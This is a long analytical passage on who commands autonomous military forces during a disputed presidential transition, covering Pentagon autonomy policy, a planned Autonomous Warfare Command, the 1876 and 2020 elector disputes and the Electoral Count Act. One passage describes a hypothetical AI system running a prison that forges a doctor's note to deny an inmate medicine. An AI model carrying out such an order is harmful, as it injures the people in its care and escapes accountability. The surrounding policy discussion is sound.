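NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days. The update is supposed to ensure that the armed forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase could mean only that a weapon must accept orders from authorised people, or it could lead to rules about how a weapon recognises them.

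The deadline was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed a more modest revision. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Senator Ruben Gallego had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what the department was considering and had not yet received an answer.

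A Department of Defense summary lists the main requirements of the previous version, from 2023. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever the weapons use force. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Each weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions.

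Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than this. One told NOTUS that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions, and credited the directive with this. But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. That version sent most proposals for autonomous weapons through a demanding review by senior officials. The 2023 wording about "appropriate" judgement doesn't clearly require a person to approve each attack either. The directive is therefore a weak guarantee if the case for human recognition depends on a person standing between the President and every weapon.

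Congress may set firmer rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels" standard into law and add detail to it. The standard has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that human operators can supervise a weapon, intervene, shut it down and take manual control, and that the system keeps records of how it selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee also broadly endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

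These powers would let an operator stop a machine that was carrying out an illegal order, but they would not help the operator determine which of two people claiming to be President had the right to give it orders.

### A headquarters for autonomous weapons

The officer who faces that question may soon run a headquarters devoted to such weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a way to speed the adoption of drones and robots throughout the armed forces. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) lists it as the country's twelfth combatant command. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers like those of the Army or Navy. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command, led by Owen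 West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that West and Strasiser set out a timetable in a memo of 30 November.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on robotics careers | 4 December 2026 |
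| Confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers | 31 December 2026 |
| Nominate the first permanent commander | 7 January 2027 |
| Reach initial operational capability | 1 October 2027 |

Vincent reports that the command needs legislation. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. Trump ordered the creation of Space Command by memorandum in 2018, so the lack of a statute might limit the new command's powers without preventing it from opening.

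If the project keeps to its timetable, the command will have been operating for almost sixteen months when the next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. By default, its commander would take orders from the President through the Secretary of Defense, like the heads of the other combatant commands. If people disputed who was President, one officer's view could determine what a large number of machines did. The Pentagon plans to send its choice for the post to Trump, so the outgoing President in 2029 may have picked the first commander, though someone else could have taken over by then.

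Control might not all sit in one place. According to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026), each service will set up its own component of the command. The published plans do not specify whether machines would accept orders only through those components. If so, a commander who backed the wrong claimant would need several subordinate headquarters to go along. If the commander could reach the machines directly, the components would offer little protection.

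### Officers who doubt an order

Most of the guidance American military law gives officers on doubtful orders concerns what the order requires them to do. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rules for military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Someone who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

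Palmer's order is one of the clear cases. O'Keefe and his co-authors cite the Pentagon's Law of War Manual and the legal scholar Dan Maurer for the view that a soldier who received it would have a duty to disobey. In less obvious cases the rules favour obedience, which makes sense because a military has to act quickly and an officer who refused every order that seemed questionable would be useless in a war.

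These rules help much less when the doubt is about who has the authority to give the order. An order to move a battalion to Washington can be lawful from the President but have no force from someone whose term ended an hour earlier, even if the wording is identical. When two claimants give conflicting orders, obeying is not a safe default for the officer, because obeying one means disobeying the other. If the officer chooses the wrong one, the presumption that orders are lawful may not protect them, since it assumes that the person giving the order had the authority to do so.

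An officer would probably try to gain time by consulting others, as the Congressional Research Service expects officers to do over a doubtful nuclear order. They could call the Secretary of Defense, though each claimant might have appointed one. They could also ask military lawyers or wait for a court to rule. This ability to delay is an advantage of keeping people in charge. Designers could program a machine to wait too, but they would have to decide in advance how long it should wait and what it should do if a foreign attack began in the meantime.

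### When few people are left to refuse

The main objection to relying on people is that automation removes the soldiers who might refuse to join a coup. If a few hundred operators can do the work of a division, a President who wants to stay in office illegally has far fewer people to win over and can choose them more carefully.

Automation also weakens the legal threats that keep officials honest. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls subordinates' fear of criminal punishment "a very powerful check" on the executive branch. An AI henchman has no such fear for itself. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny an inmate medicine, which permanently damages the inmate's eyesight. The inmate can sue a human warden, but if an AI system running the prison does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because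 the software isn't a legal person, the staff were deceived and the state is immune. In the armed forces, replacing subordinates with machines leaves fewer people who might refuse an order for fear of prison.

Supporters of human control can answer that governments choose how many people to keep. The simplest way to keep people would be to ban government AI agents or sharply limit them. O'Keefe and his co-authors take no firm position on such limits but are sceptical because the public would lose the benefits of more efficient government. The Pentagon also plans to keep people. Hegseth is creating new military specialties for what he calls "autonomous warfighters", and the Senate draft would require human supervision.

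This answer is only partly convincing. Neither NSPM-11 nor the provisions of the Senate draft described here set a minimum number of people who must agree before a large operation. One operator supervising a thousand drones could satisfy a supervision requirement, and an off-switch would not help if the only person who could reach it supported the coup. Forethought's proposal that several officials approve large operations comes closer to filling this gap, especially if the President cannot replace them all at once.

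The objection is probably less pressing for January 2029 than it sounds. The new command is due to reach only its initial capability in late 2027, and the armed forces will still employ many people who can refuse orders. If later governments cut those numbers, the human check will become less reliable, because a small group of officers would then choose between rival Presidents. Those officers would still need evidence of who had won, and the obvious sources would be the governors' certificates and the count in Congress.

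## Rival certificates before 2020 and the Electoral Count Act of 1887

An officer or machine that relies on the governors' certificates needs each state to send only one result. After the election of 7 November 1876, Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and Oregon sent Congress rival sets of electoral votes, and the presidency depended on which ones Congress counted. Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, had 184 undisputed votes, one short of a majority. Rutherford Hayes, the Republican, had 165 and needed all 20 disputed votes to win.

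### The papers of 1876

In the three southern states, Republican-controlled boards canvassed the votes and threw out ballots they attributed to fraud or intimidation. In Louisiana, where early tallies put Tilden more than 6,000 votes ahead, the board rejected over 15,000 ballots, about 13,000 of them for Tilden. Democrats had terrorised Republican voters, Black and white, and Republican officials sometimes responded with fraud, so neither side's totals reliably showed what voters wanted.

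On 6 December, both parties' electors met and voted in all four states. *Objections at the Electoral Count*, in Hinds' Precedents, an official compilation of congressional practice, describes the papers they sent to Washington.

| State | Disputed votes | Papers for Hayes | Papers for Tilden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 4 | Certificate from Governor Marcellus Stearns | Votes without the governor's certificate, then a certificate from the next governor on 26 January 1877 |
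| Louisiana | 8 | Certificate from Governor William Kellogg | Certificate from John McEnery, who also claimed to be governor |
| South Carolina | 7 | Certificate from Governor Daniel Chamberlain and the secretary of state | Votes without a governor's certificate |
| Oregon | 1 | The secretary of state's official results, without a governor's certificate | Certificate from Governor La Fayette Grover |

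Florida's new governor, a Democrat, took office only after the electors had voted. In Louisiana, Kellogg and McEnery each certified a slate of electors that included himself.

Oregon's voters had clearly chosen Hayes, but one of his electors, John Watts, was a postmaster on election day, and the Constitution bars federal officeholders from serving as electors. Governor Grover, a Democrat, therefore certified E. A. Cronin, who had received about a thousand fewer votes than Watts. The other two Republican electors refused to work with Cronin, so he appointed two men to replace them, and his group reported two votes for Hayes and one for Tilden. Watts, who had by then resigned as postmaster, also resigned as an elector. His two Republican colleagues then chose him to fill the vacancy, and the three reported three votes for Hayes.

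Cronin's certificate put the Republicans in a difficult position. USDCHS's *When Is a Postmaster Like the Man in the Moon* (2017) explains that Democrats hoped Republicans would ask Congress to look behind it, because it would then be hard to refuse the same scrutiny in the South. If Congress accepted the certificates of Stearns, Kellogg, Chamberlain and Grover without looking behind them, Tilden would win by 185 electoral votes to 184.

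### Who could choose between them

Under the Constitution, the President of the Senate opens the certificates "and the votes shall then be counted". Point of Order's *How to Count to 270* (2016) observes that this gives nobody an express power to count, and seems to treat counting as arithmetic. But if a state sends two sets of votes, someone must decide which set to add up.

The Vice President had died in 1875, so a Republican senator, Thomas Ferry, would preside over the count. Many Republicans thought he could choose between the rival certificates. *The Electoral Counts, 1877 to 1905*, in Hinds' Precedents, records the opposite position of a committee in the Democratic House, which held that Ferry could only keep the certificates safe and open them, and that Congress could not count any vote against the House's judgement. Each theory would probably have given the presidency to its supporters'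 candidate.

A rule from 1865 required both houses to agree before Congress counted a disputed vote. In 1873 Louisiana sent two sets of papers, one certified by the governor and the other by a man acting as secretary of state, and both houses voted to count neither. Arkansas also lost its votes, after senators found no governor's certificate and doubted that the seal was the state's great seal. The lost votes did not change who won. In 1877 the rule could have allowed the House to block Hayes on its own, and some members of its committee argued that the rule was no longer in force.

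In January 1877 Congress agreed on a temporary Electoral Commission of five representatives, five senators and five Supreme Court justices. If a state sent rival certificates, the commission's choice would stand unless both houses overturned it. Its designers expected seven Republicans, seven Democrats and an independent, Justice David Davis. But the Illinois legislature elected Davis to the Senate, he withdrew from the commission, and a Republican justice took his place.

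The commission refused to hear evidence from outside the papers about who had really won Florida. It accepted Stearns's certificate because the certificate followed the state canvassers' decision, and ignored everything that Florida's courts, legislature and new governor did after the electors voted. It treated Louisiana and South Carolina the same way. But it rejected the Oregon governor's certificate, reasoning that state law gave the canvass to the secretary of state alone, so Grover had no authority to replace Watts with Cronin.

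These decisions are consistent with the rule that a state's canvassers determine the result and the governor's certificate is only evidence of what they decided. But the rule protected the canvassers from any inquiry into fraud, and the same eight Republicans outvoted seven Democrats in each case, giving Hayes all twenty votes.

The House repeatedly voted to reject the commission's decisions, the Senate upheld them, and Democrats tried to delay the count. Late in the proceedings, Representative Abram Hewitt, the Democratic national chairman, produced a package that supposedly held a second set of votes from Vermont, which Hayes had easily won. Ferry refused it because it had not reached him by the deadline.

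Congress finished the electoral count at about four in the morning on 2 March, two days before the new term began. The next day the House passed a resolution stating its opinion that Tilden had been duly elected. Because 4 March was a Sunday, organisers had set the inauguration for Monday. According to Simpson (1992), in *Ulysses S. Grant and the Electoral Crisis of 1876-77*, President Grant and his Secretary of State feared chaos if anyone could doubt who was President on the Sunday. They persuaded Hayes to take the oath privately at a White House dinner on Saturday evening. Grant was still in office then, so a machine that treated the oath as the moment of transfer would have changed commanders too early.

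### What Grant did with the army

Grant remained the undisputed commander-in-chief during the count, so the army did not have to choose between Hayes and Tilden. But his orders influenced which papers reached Washington. In a telegram reprinted in Georgia Historic Newspapers, he told General William Sherman to have commanders in Louisiana and Florida keep order and see that the canvassing boards were "unmolested in the performance of their duties". Simpson argues that because Republicans controlled the boards, protecting them ensured that each state would produce at least one set of papers for Hayes.

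Grant's *Special Message* to the House in January 1877 gave a less partisan reason for the troop movements. He wrote that he had put no troops at the polling places. After the election he sent soldiers to Florida and moved those already in Louisiana because he feared that violent groups would destroy the local returns. Both accounts may be right, since protecting the canvass was a lawful task that also helped his party.

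In other respects Grant was restrained. He refused to let the army break up a rival Democratic legislature in South Carolina or install either party's claimant as governor. He posted infantry, artillery and a warship around Washington, which led some Democrats to predict he would impose Hayes or make himself dictator. But he told Hewitt he would carry out whatever Congress decided, even if that meant handing over to Tilden, and he lobbied for the commission against the wishes of Hayes's supporters.

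Grant's conduct shows a limit of the certification rule, because automated forces would still obey the outgoing President during the canvass. A less scrupulous President could order them to protect one canvassing board and leave another to a mob.

### The rules of 1887

Congress took ten years to replace the temporary commission with permanent rules. The Electoral Count Act, which President Grover Cleveland signed in February 1887, tried to leave as many disputes as possible to the states. If a state settled a dispute under a law passed before election day, and did so at least six days before the electors met, its decision bound Congress. Lawyers call this deadline the safe harbour. A state that missed it lost that protection, but Congress could still count its votes.

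One senator and one representative could force a debate by signing a written objection. The two houses then separated, debated for up to two hours and voted. If a state had sent only one set of votes, from electors whom the governor had lawfully certified, Congress could reject a vote only if both houses agreed that it was not "regularly given", for instance because the elector had taken a bribe.

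The Act had three rules for rival sets of votes:

- If the state had made one decision within the safe harbour, Congress had to count the votes of the electors named in it.
- If two state authorities each claimed to have made the decision, Congress could count a set of votes only if both houses agreed on which authority was the lawful one.
- If the state had made no such decision, both houses had to agree on which electors the state had lawfully appointed.

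If the houses still disagreed after applying these rules, Congress was to count the votes of the electors whom the governor had certified under the state seal.

The tie-breaker's scope is unclear. L. Kinvin Wroth (1960) thought it covered only states that had made no safe-harbour decision. Siegel (2004), in *The Conscientious Congressman's Guide to the Electoral Count Act of 1887*, argued that it also covered a state with two competing decisions. The text allows either reading. It puts many of the rules into one 275-word sentence, and Siegel calls the Act "turgid and repetitious" in the same paper, in a passage quoted by Ursini.

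Suppose Adams has 265 electoral votes, Baker has 253, and the last state's 20 votes would give either of them a majority. Before the deadline, the state's election board declares Adams the winner and its supreme court declares Baker the winner. The governor certifies Baker's electors. The House then backs Adams's electors, and the Senate backs Baker's.

| Reading of the Act | What happens to the 20 votes | Result |
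|---|---|---|
| Siegel's | Congress counts them for Baker | Baker wins with 273 |
| Wroth's, with a majority of all 538 electors required | Congress counts neither set | Nobody reaches 270, so the House chooses the President |
| Wroth's, with a majority of the remaining 518 required | Congress counts neither set | Adams wins with 265, since 260 is enough |

The last two rows differ because Congress never settled whether discarding a state's votes also lowers the number needed to win. The same certificates could therefore make Baker President, make Adams President or send the choice to the House. Engineers who programmed a machine to apply the Act would have had to pick one of these outcomes in advance.

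The tie-breaker also depended on agreement about who the governor was, which was part of the dispute in Louisiana in 1876. Senator George Hoar, who proposed the tie-breaker, accepted that Congress might still have to reject a state's votes if the state had two rival governments. In Oregon, the governor had certified Cronin instead of Watts. The houses disagreed over Watts in 1877, so a rule favouring the governor's certificate would have counted Cronin's vote for Tilden and made Tilden President, unless Congress had treated the secretary of state's canvass as a binding decision.

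Some scholars doubted that Congress could make such rules. Kesavan argued that the Act's central provisions were unconstitutional, though he conceded that most lawyers disagreed. For more than a century these problems had little practical effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Electoral Vote Counts in Congress* found only one objection between 1887 and the time the report was written. That objection, made in 1969, concerned an elector who had ignored his state's vote. In 2005 one senator joined an objection to Ohio's votes, and both houses stopped the count to debate it before the Senate rejected it by 74 to 1. The 2022 reform replaced these rules.

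### Hawaii's second slate

Hawaii voted in its first presidential election in 1960. The first count put Richard Nixon 141 votes ahead of John F. Kennedy. The acting governor signed a certificate for Nixon's electors before the safe-harbour date, according to Take Care's *How to Decide a Very Close Election for Presidential Electors Part 2*. But a judge had ordered a recount and, according to Roll Call (2020), rejected Republican attempts to stop it.

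The recount was unfinished on 19 December, when federal law required electors to vote. According to Election Law Blog, Nixon's three electors met at the state capitol at two in the afternoon and finished within 45 minutes, while Kennedy's electors watched from across the room. Kennedy's electors then sat down at the same table, filled out their own certificates and mailed them to Congress, though no state official had authorised them to vote.

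Kennedy won the Hawaii recount by 115 votes, and the state's Republican governor then certified Kennedy's electors. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that a state judge also approved the new certificate, and that it arrived after the deadline. As Vice President, Nixon presided over the count in January 1961. He suggested counting the votes of Kennedy's electors, and Congress did so without objection. This did not affect the outcome, because Kennedy had already won the presidency without Hawaii.

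Kennedy's electors met on the required day, which protected their votes. Judge Ronald Jamieson treated that meeting as an important reason why Congress could still count the votes after the recount, according to Politico's reporting, summarised by Raw Story. Nixon said that his own ruling should not serve as a precedent.

It would be hard to program a machine to agree with Congress on both Florida and Hawaii. In both states a governor certified a second slate after the electors had voted. The commission ignored Florida's late certificate, while Congress accepted Hawaii's, so a rule that always trusted the first certificate, or always the latest, would get one of the two states wrong. A designer could make an exception for court-ordered recounts, but Tilden's supporters in Florida also had a court ruling in their favor.

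### The deadline in 2000

Few observers had heard of the 1887 Act before the 2000 election, according to a paper co-written by the political scientist Robert Mickey. That year the contest between George W. Bush and Al Gore depended on Florida, where the state supreme court had ordered a further recount. On 12 December, the safe-harbour date, the US Supreme Court stopped the recount in *Bush v. Gore*. The majority relied on the state court's view that Florida's legislature wanted the safe harbour's protection, and found that no constitutionally adequate recount could be finished that day.

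Federal law didn't require Florida to finish by then. The electors would not vote until 18 December, and Congress would not count their votes until January. In effect, the optional deadline became final, so the recount stopped unfinished and Bush's certified lead stood. Three justices cited Hawaii as a reason to let the counting continue.

That gave lawyers two reasons to mention Hawaii in 2020, when groups of Republicans voted as electors in states that Joe Biden had won. The Federalist's *The Left's 2020 Fake Electors Narrative Is Fake News* (2023) reports that lawyers for David Shafer, one of those electors in Georgia, cited both Kennedy's electors and the justices. They argued that Shafer had voted to keep a remedy available in case Donald Trump won a pending lawsuit. Politico, as quoted in AlterNet's *This GOP defense for Trump's alternate electors was debunked 60 years ago* (2022),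 called the 1960 certificate "remarkably similar" to those from 2020.

The circumstances were less similar. PolitiFact's *No, key swing states did not cast electoral votes* points out that in Hawaii, a court-backed recount was already under way when Kennedy's electors met. The recount then changed the result, and the governor certified them. No governor certified the alternate electors of 2020. A pending lawsuit might justify casting a provisional vote, but that vote could become the state's choice only if the lawsuit succeeded.

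## The alternate electors of 2020–21 and the armed forces

By 14 December 2020, officials in Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had certified that Joe Biden had won their states, and his electors met that day to cast their votes. Groups of Republicans also met in those states, signed papers giving the states' votes to Donald Trump, and sent the papers to Washington. Trump's advisers then tried to persuade Vice President Mike Pence to use them as a reason to discard Biden's votes.

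The fullest account is the House January 6 committee's *Fake Electors and the “The President of the Senate Strategy”* (2022), a chapter of its final report. The committee heard more than 70 witnesses in nine public hearings, according to its *Executive Summary*. It considered the scheme illegal and described it in strong language. But much of the chapter consists of the participants' emails, text messages and memos, which are good evidence of what they planned, even for readers who distrust the committee.

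### How the plan changed in four weeks

Kenneth Chesebro, a lawyer who volunteered for the Trump campaign, wrote his first memo on 18 November, about Wisconsin alone. Federal law requires all electors to vote on the same day, so a candidate who won a lawsuit after that day might have no electoral votes from that state. Chesebro proposed that Trump's electors meet on 14 December anyway and cast placeholder votes, which would count only if a court or perhaps the state legislature later ruled for Trump. At this stage the plan resembled what Kennedy's electors had done in Hawaii in 1960.

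In a second memo, on 9 December, Chesebro suggested that Congress could also recognise the electors afterwards, so Trump would no longer have to win a lawsuit. He told an organiser in Nevada by email that sending the votes to Congress would "keep alive the possibility that the votes could be flipped to Trump". He also warned the campaign that state rules on how electors must vote made the plan "somewhat dicey" in Georgia and Pennsylvania and "very problematic" in Nevada, where the secretary of state had to preside over the electors' meeting. The secretary, a Republican, had already signed a certificate for Biden's electors.

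On 13 December Chesebro sent Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, an email about what he called the "President of the Senate" strategy. He argued that Vice President Pence could claim sole power to count the votes and to decide how to handle conflicting ones. Pence could then throw out Biden's votes from any state in which Trump's supporters had also voted, simply because there were two sets. The alternate votes had originally been meant for use if a lawsuit succeeded, but under this plan Trump could win without one.

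Trump had adopted the plan by about 7 or 8 December, as the campaign lawyer Joshua Findlay understood it. Trump called Ronna McDaniel, the chair of the Republican National Committee, and put the law professor John Eastman on the line. Eastman asked her to help assemble electors in case the lawsuits changed any results, and she agreed.

The campaign's senior lawyers withdrew after 11 December, when the Supreme Court rejected Texas's lawsuit against the results in four of the states. They no longer thought a court could realistically find that Trump had won. Matthew Morgan, the campaign's general counsel, told the committee that without a certificate of ascertainment he considered the electors "not valid". Giuliani took over the project, Chesebro drafted the documents, and Michael Roman, who ran the campaign's election day operations, organised the search for people to sign them.

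### Who signed and what they signed

The groups filled every elector's place in the seven states, so 84 people signed. Fourteen of the Republicans originally nominated as electors did not take part, and substitutes replaced them. One of the fourteen, Tom Marino, a former congressman and prosecutor from Pennsylvania, explained that the attorney general had found nothing wrong with the election and that this was good enough for him.

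Some of those who signed also had doubts. Andrew Hitt, chairman of the Wisconsin Republican Party, texted a colleague, "These guys are up to no good", but he took part. In Pennsylvania, the party's lawyer told the campaign that worried electors had expected a ballot form conditional on the governor's certification, a promise to cover their legal costs, and a formal legal opinion. They had received a memo from Chesebro that called the plan for their state "dicey".

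The documents were not identical, and the differences later mattered to prosecutors.

| State | People who signed | How they described themselves | Problems with the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 11 | The state's "duly elected and qualified Electors" | No state seal, no sign that the governor had supplied them |
| Georgia | 16 | The same | As in Arizona, and substitutes without the governor's approval |
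| Michigan | 16 | The same | Missed the deadline |
| Nevada | 6 | The same | As in Arizona |
| New Mexico | 5 | People who might later turn out to be the electors | As in Georgia |
| Pennsylvania | 20 | Electors only if a final court order or other legal proceeding recognised them | As in Georgia |
| Wisconsin | 10 | The same as in Arizona | Missed the deadline |

The Senate Parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had noted most of these problems by 3 January. The most serious was that the alternate electors in all seven states had no certificate of ascertainment to attach to their votes, because no governor had issued one naming them.

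Michigan's papers were also wrong about where the group met. The signers declared that they had assembled in the State Capitol in Lansing at two in the afternoon, but they had signed earlier that day at the state party's headquarters, where staff told them not to bring in their phones. They then marched to the Capitol but could not get in.

Because the papers lacked that certificate, the National Archives did not treat any of them as electoral votes. It kept them as records and in 2021 gave copies to American Oversight, a watchdog group that had requested them. On 6 January, however, an aide to Senator Ron Johnson texted that the Archivist had not received the papers from Michigan and Wisconsin.

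### What Pence was supposed to do

Eastman's two-page memo of 23 December began with the claim that "7 states have transmitted dual slates of electors". He wanted Pence to set aside the votes of all seven. Biden had won 306 electoral votes and Trump 232, so the result would depend on what happened to the 84 votes from those states and on how many votes made a majority.

| What happens to the 84 votes | Biden | Trump | Needed to win | Result |
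|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pence counts those of the certified electors | 306 | 232 | 270 | Biden wins |
| Pence discards them and takes a majority of the remaining 454 | 222 | 232 | 228 | Trump wins |
| Pence discards them and takes a majority of all 538 | 222 | 232 | 270 | The House chooses |
| Pence counts those of the alternate electors | 222 | 316 | 270 | Trump wins |

Eastman preferred the second row and kept the third as a fallback. In the House, each state delegation would have had one vote, and Republicans controlled a majority of the delegations. His plan exploited the old uncertainty about how many votes make a majority once some are discarded.

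Neither of these outcomes required Pence to accept the alternate electors' votes as valid. In the email accompanying his memo, Eastman wrote that having several slates demonstrated "the uncertainty of either. That should be enough." By this reasoning, any group of party members could have put a state's result in doubt by signing a document, even if the other side had won by a large margin.

In a longer memo of 3 January, Eastman called the Vice President the "ultimate arbiter" and added the option of delay, in which Pence would send the question back to the state legislatures to reconsider their results. Trump and his allies had already asked legislators to replace Biden's electors, but no legislature had agreed. Even Senator Mike Lee, who had spent a month encouraging the idea of legislatures endorsing Trump's electors, told a Trump adviser on 30 December that he saw no valid basis for objecting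 to Biden's, and he called the plan for 6 January "a dangerous idea".

Eastman's theory revived the argument many Republicans made in 1877 for the presiding officer's power. But governors had signed several of the rival papers that year. Eastman was asking Pence to find a conflict in states where officials had named only one set of electors. Pence was also a candidate, so under this theory he could have awarded himself a second term.

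The Republican congressman Louie Gohmert and Arizona's alternate electors sued Pence in late December to get a court to endorse the theory. They argued that the 1887 Act was unconstitutional and that Pence alone could decide which votes to count. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit on 1 January because the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning that they were not entitled to bring it. An appeals court agreed the next day, so neither court ruled on the theory.

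Pence told Trump on 5 January that he had no power to block Biden's votes. In a letter to Congress the next day, he wrote that no Vice President had ever claimed such authority and that he did not believe the country's founders would have given it to one person. His counsel, Greg Jacob, had advised him that Eastman's plan would violate several provisions of the 1887 Act. Jacob later testified that Eastman had conceded, when pressed, that the Supreme Court would reject the theory unanimously.

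### The count on 6 and 7 January

The campaign was still trying to deliver papers on the day of the count. The Michigan and Wisconsin sets had not arrived by post, so staff arranged to fly them to Washington. Shortly before the joint session, Senator Johnson's chief of staff texted Chris Hodgson, an aide to Pence, that Johnson needed to hand the Vice President something. Hodgson asked what it was, then replied, "Do not give that to him." The papers never reached Pence. Johnson has said that his involvement lasted a couple of seconds.

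The session opened shortly after 1 p.m. Pence changed the script that earlier Vice Presidents had used. For each state he announced that, on the parliamentarians' advice, the paper he was presenting was the only one that had been submitted as a return from the state and had a state authority's certificate attached. The new wording explained why he was not presenting the alternate electors' votes to Congress.

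Members objected to Biden's votes from all of the seven states but New Mexico. Only the objections to Arizona and Pennsylvania were signed by both a senator and a representative, as the 1887 Act required. The two chambers had separated to debate Arizona when rioters broke into the Capitol, and they did not resume until the evening. The Senate then rejected the Arizona objection by 93 votes to 6 and the House by 303 to 121. The Pennsylvania objection failed by 92 to 7 in the Senate and 282 to 138 in the House. Pence declared Biden the winner at about 3:40 a.m. on 7 January, more than fourteen hours after the session began.

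The objectors were not close to succeeding, because they needed a majority in both chambers. But almost a third of House members voted to reject Pennsylvania's electors, even though the governor had certified them and no rival set had official support.

The papers were poor forgeries, since anyone who checked for a seal, a governor's signature or an attached certificate could have seen that they did not come from the state government. They could have worked only if someone with real authority had chosen to act on them. Pence might have done so, or a state legislature might have adopted Trump's electors after the fact. A letter drafted at the Justice Department, which mentioned competing slates in Georgia and several other states, could have helped to persuade the legislatures, but the Acting Attorney General and his deputy refused to send it.

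Trump's team therefore focused on persuading officials. Certificates that were harder to forge would not have protected the count from a Vice President who accepted Eastman's argument. Pence's refusal mattered a great deal, as did the earlier refusals by state legislators and Justice Department officials.

### The draft order to seize voting machines

Some of Trump's allies also wanted to use the armed forces. On 18 December the retired general Michael Flynn, the lawyer Sidney Powell and others met Trump at the White House and urged him to sign a draft executive order. Under the order, the Secretary of Defense would have had to seize voting machines and election records immediately and report on them within 60 days. The draft was dated 16 December, so the report would have been due in mid-February, more than three weeks after Trump's term ended. Trump would also have appointed a special counsel,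 a job Powell proposed for herself.

The draft order set aside the states' certificates and relied on claims of foreign interference and on a report alleging that voting machines in Antrim County, Michigan, had produced false results. A hand count of the county's ballots on 17 December had almost exactly matched the certified totals. White House lawyers opposed the order, and Trump did not sign it.

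If he had signed, nobody in the military could have objected that he lacked authority to give orders, because his term still had a month to run. Officers could have refused only because the order itself was illegal, and they would have had to decide that quickly, while facing a presidential document that cited national security powers.

Flynn had suggested on television that Trump could use the military to rerun the election in states he had lost. On the day of the meeting, the Army's civilian secretary, Ryan McCarthy, and its most senior general, James McConville, responded publicly that the military had no role in determining the outcome of an American election.

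### How military leaders identified the winner

On 3 January 2021 the *Washington Post* published a letter from all ten living former defense secretaries, including Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld and Mark Esper, whom Trump had dismissed in November. They wrote that the time for questioning the results had passed, citing recounts, audits, court rulings and two formal steps: "Governors have certified the results. And the electoral college has voted."

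The letter warned that officials who used the military to settle an election dispute could face criminal penalties. It also called on the acting Secretary of Defense, Christopher Miller, and his subordinates to help with the transition and do nothing to undermine the result. The ten were former officials and could not give orders, but they had served Presidents of both parties. Before Congress had counted the votes, they publicly told serving officers what evidence to look at.

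The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, waited until after the count to say who would be the next commander-in-chief. In a message to the whole force on 12 January, General Mark Milley and the seven other members condemned the attack on the Capitol and wrote that Biden would become the 46th commander-in-chief on 20 January, "confirmed by the states and the courts, and certified by Congress". The wording is imprecise about who certifies what, but the chiefs gave the right date for the transfer and did not suggest that Biden had any authority before then.

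The message did not transfer command either. It only informed service members of a transfer that was about to happen by law. It was unusual because in a normal transition nobody needs to tell the armed forces who their next commander will be.

Both groups relied on the same official process, although the former secretaries wrote too early to cite the count in Congress. Neither group offered its own judgement about how people had voted in Georgia or Arizona. This is some evidence that senior officers would look to certified results in a disputed transition, but it is limited because in January 2021 the governors, the courts and Congress all pointed to the same person. Officers would have faced a harder question if two governors had claimed the same state, or if the count had stopped on 6 January and not resumed.

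### Preserving a claim or deceiving Congress

The alternate electors' main defence is that they were preserving Trump's rights while lawsuits continued. Defence lawyers in Arizona also argued that the 1887 Act allowed people to send Congress more than one slate when a result was in dispute. *Arizona Supreme Court denies prosecutor appeal against sending fake elector case back* (Billeaud, 2026) reports that a Phoenix judge found that prosecutors had never shown the grand jury the Act's text. The Arizona Supreme Court let the ruling stand, so prosecutors had to start again with a new grand jury.

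Nevada's six alternate electors went further and described their ceremony, which they held outside the legislature and broadcast online, as "political theater" meant to publicise their concerns about the election. Prosecutors replied that the six wanted Pence to mistake their certificate for real electoral votes. According to ABC News' *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging certificate* (2026), Judge Mary Kay Holthus sided with the defence in August 2026, reasoning that people who openly announce what they are doing, and why, are less likely to be attempting fraud. She also found that prosecutors had withheld from the grand jury evidence that favoured the defendants.

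The argument based on openness is weaker in Georgia. A campaign worker there asked the participants for "complete secrecy" and instructed them to tell the guards at the Capitol that they were meeting one of two state senators. When a journalist tried to enter the room, a man at the door called the gathering an "education meeting".

The claim about pending lawsuits is also stronger for some people than for others. Signers in Pennsylvania and New Mexico wrote the condition into their papers, as one would expect of people who wanted only to protect a legal claim. Signers in the other five states could have done the same, but many of them had not seen Chesebro's emails and may have believed that their votes would count only after a court victory. The campaign's election day director in Georgia told the committee that he and others had been "useful idiots" and that he would never have helped if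 he had known that the senior lawyers had withdrawn.

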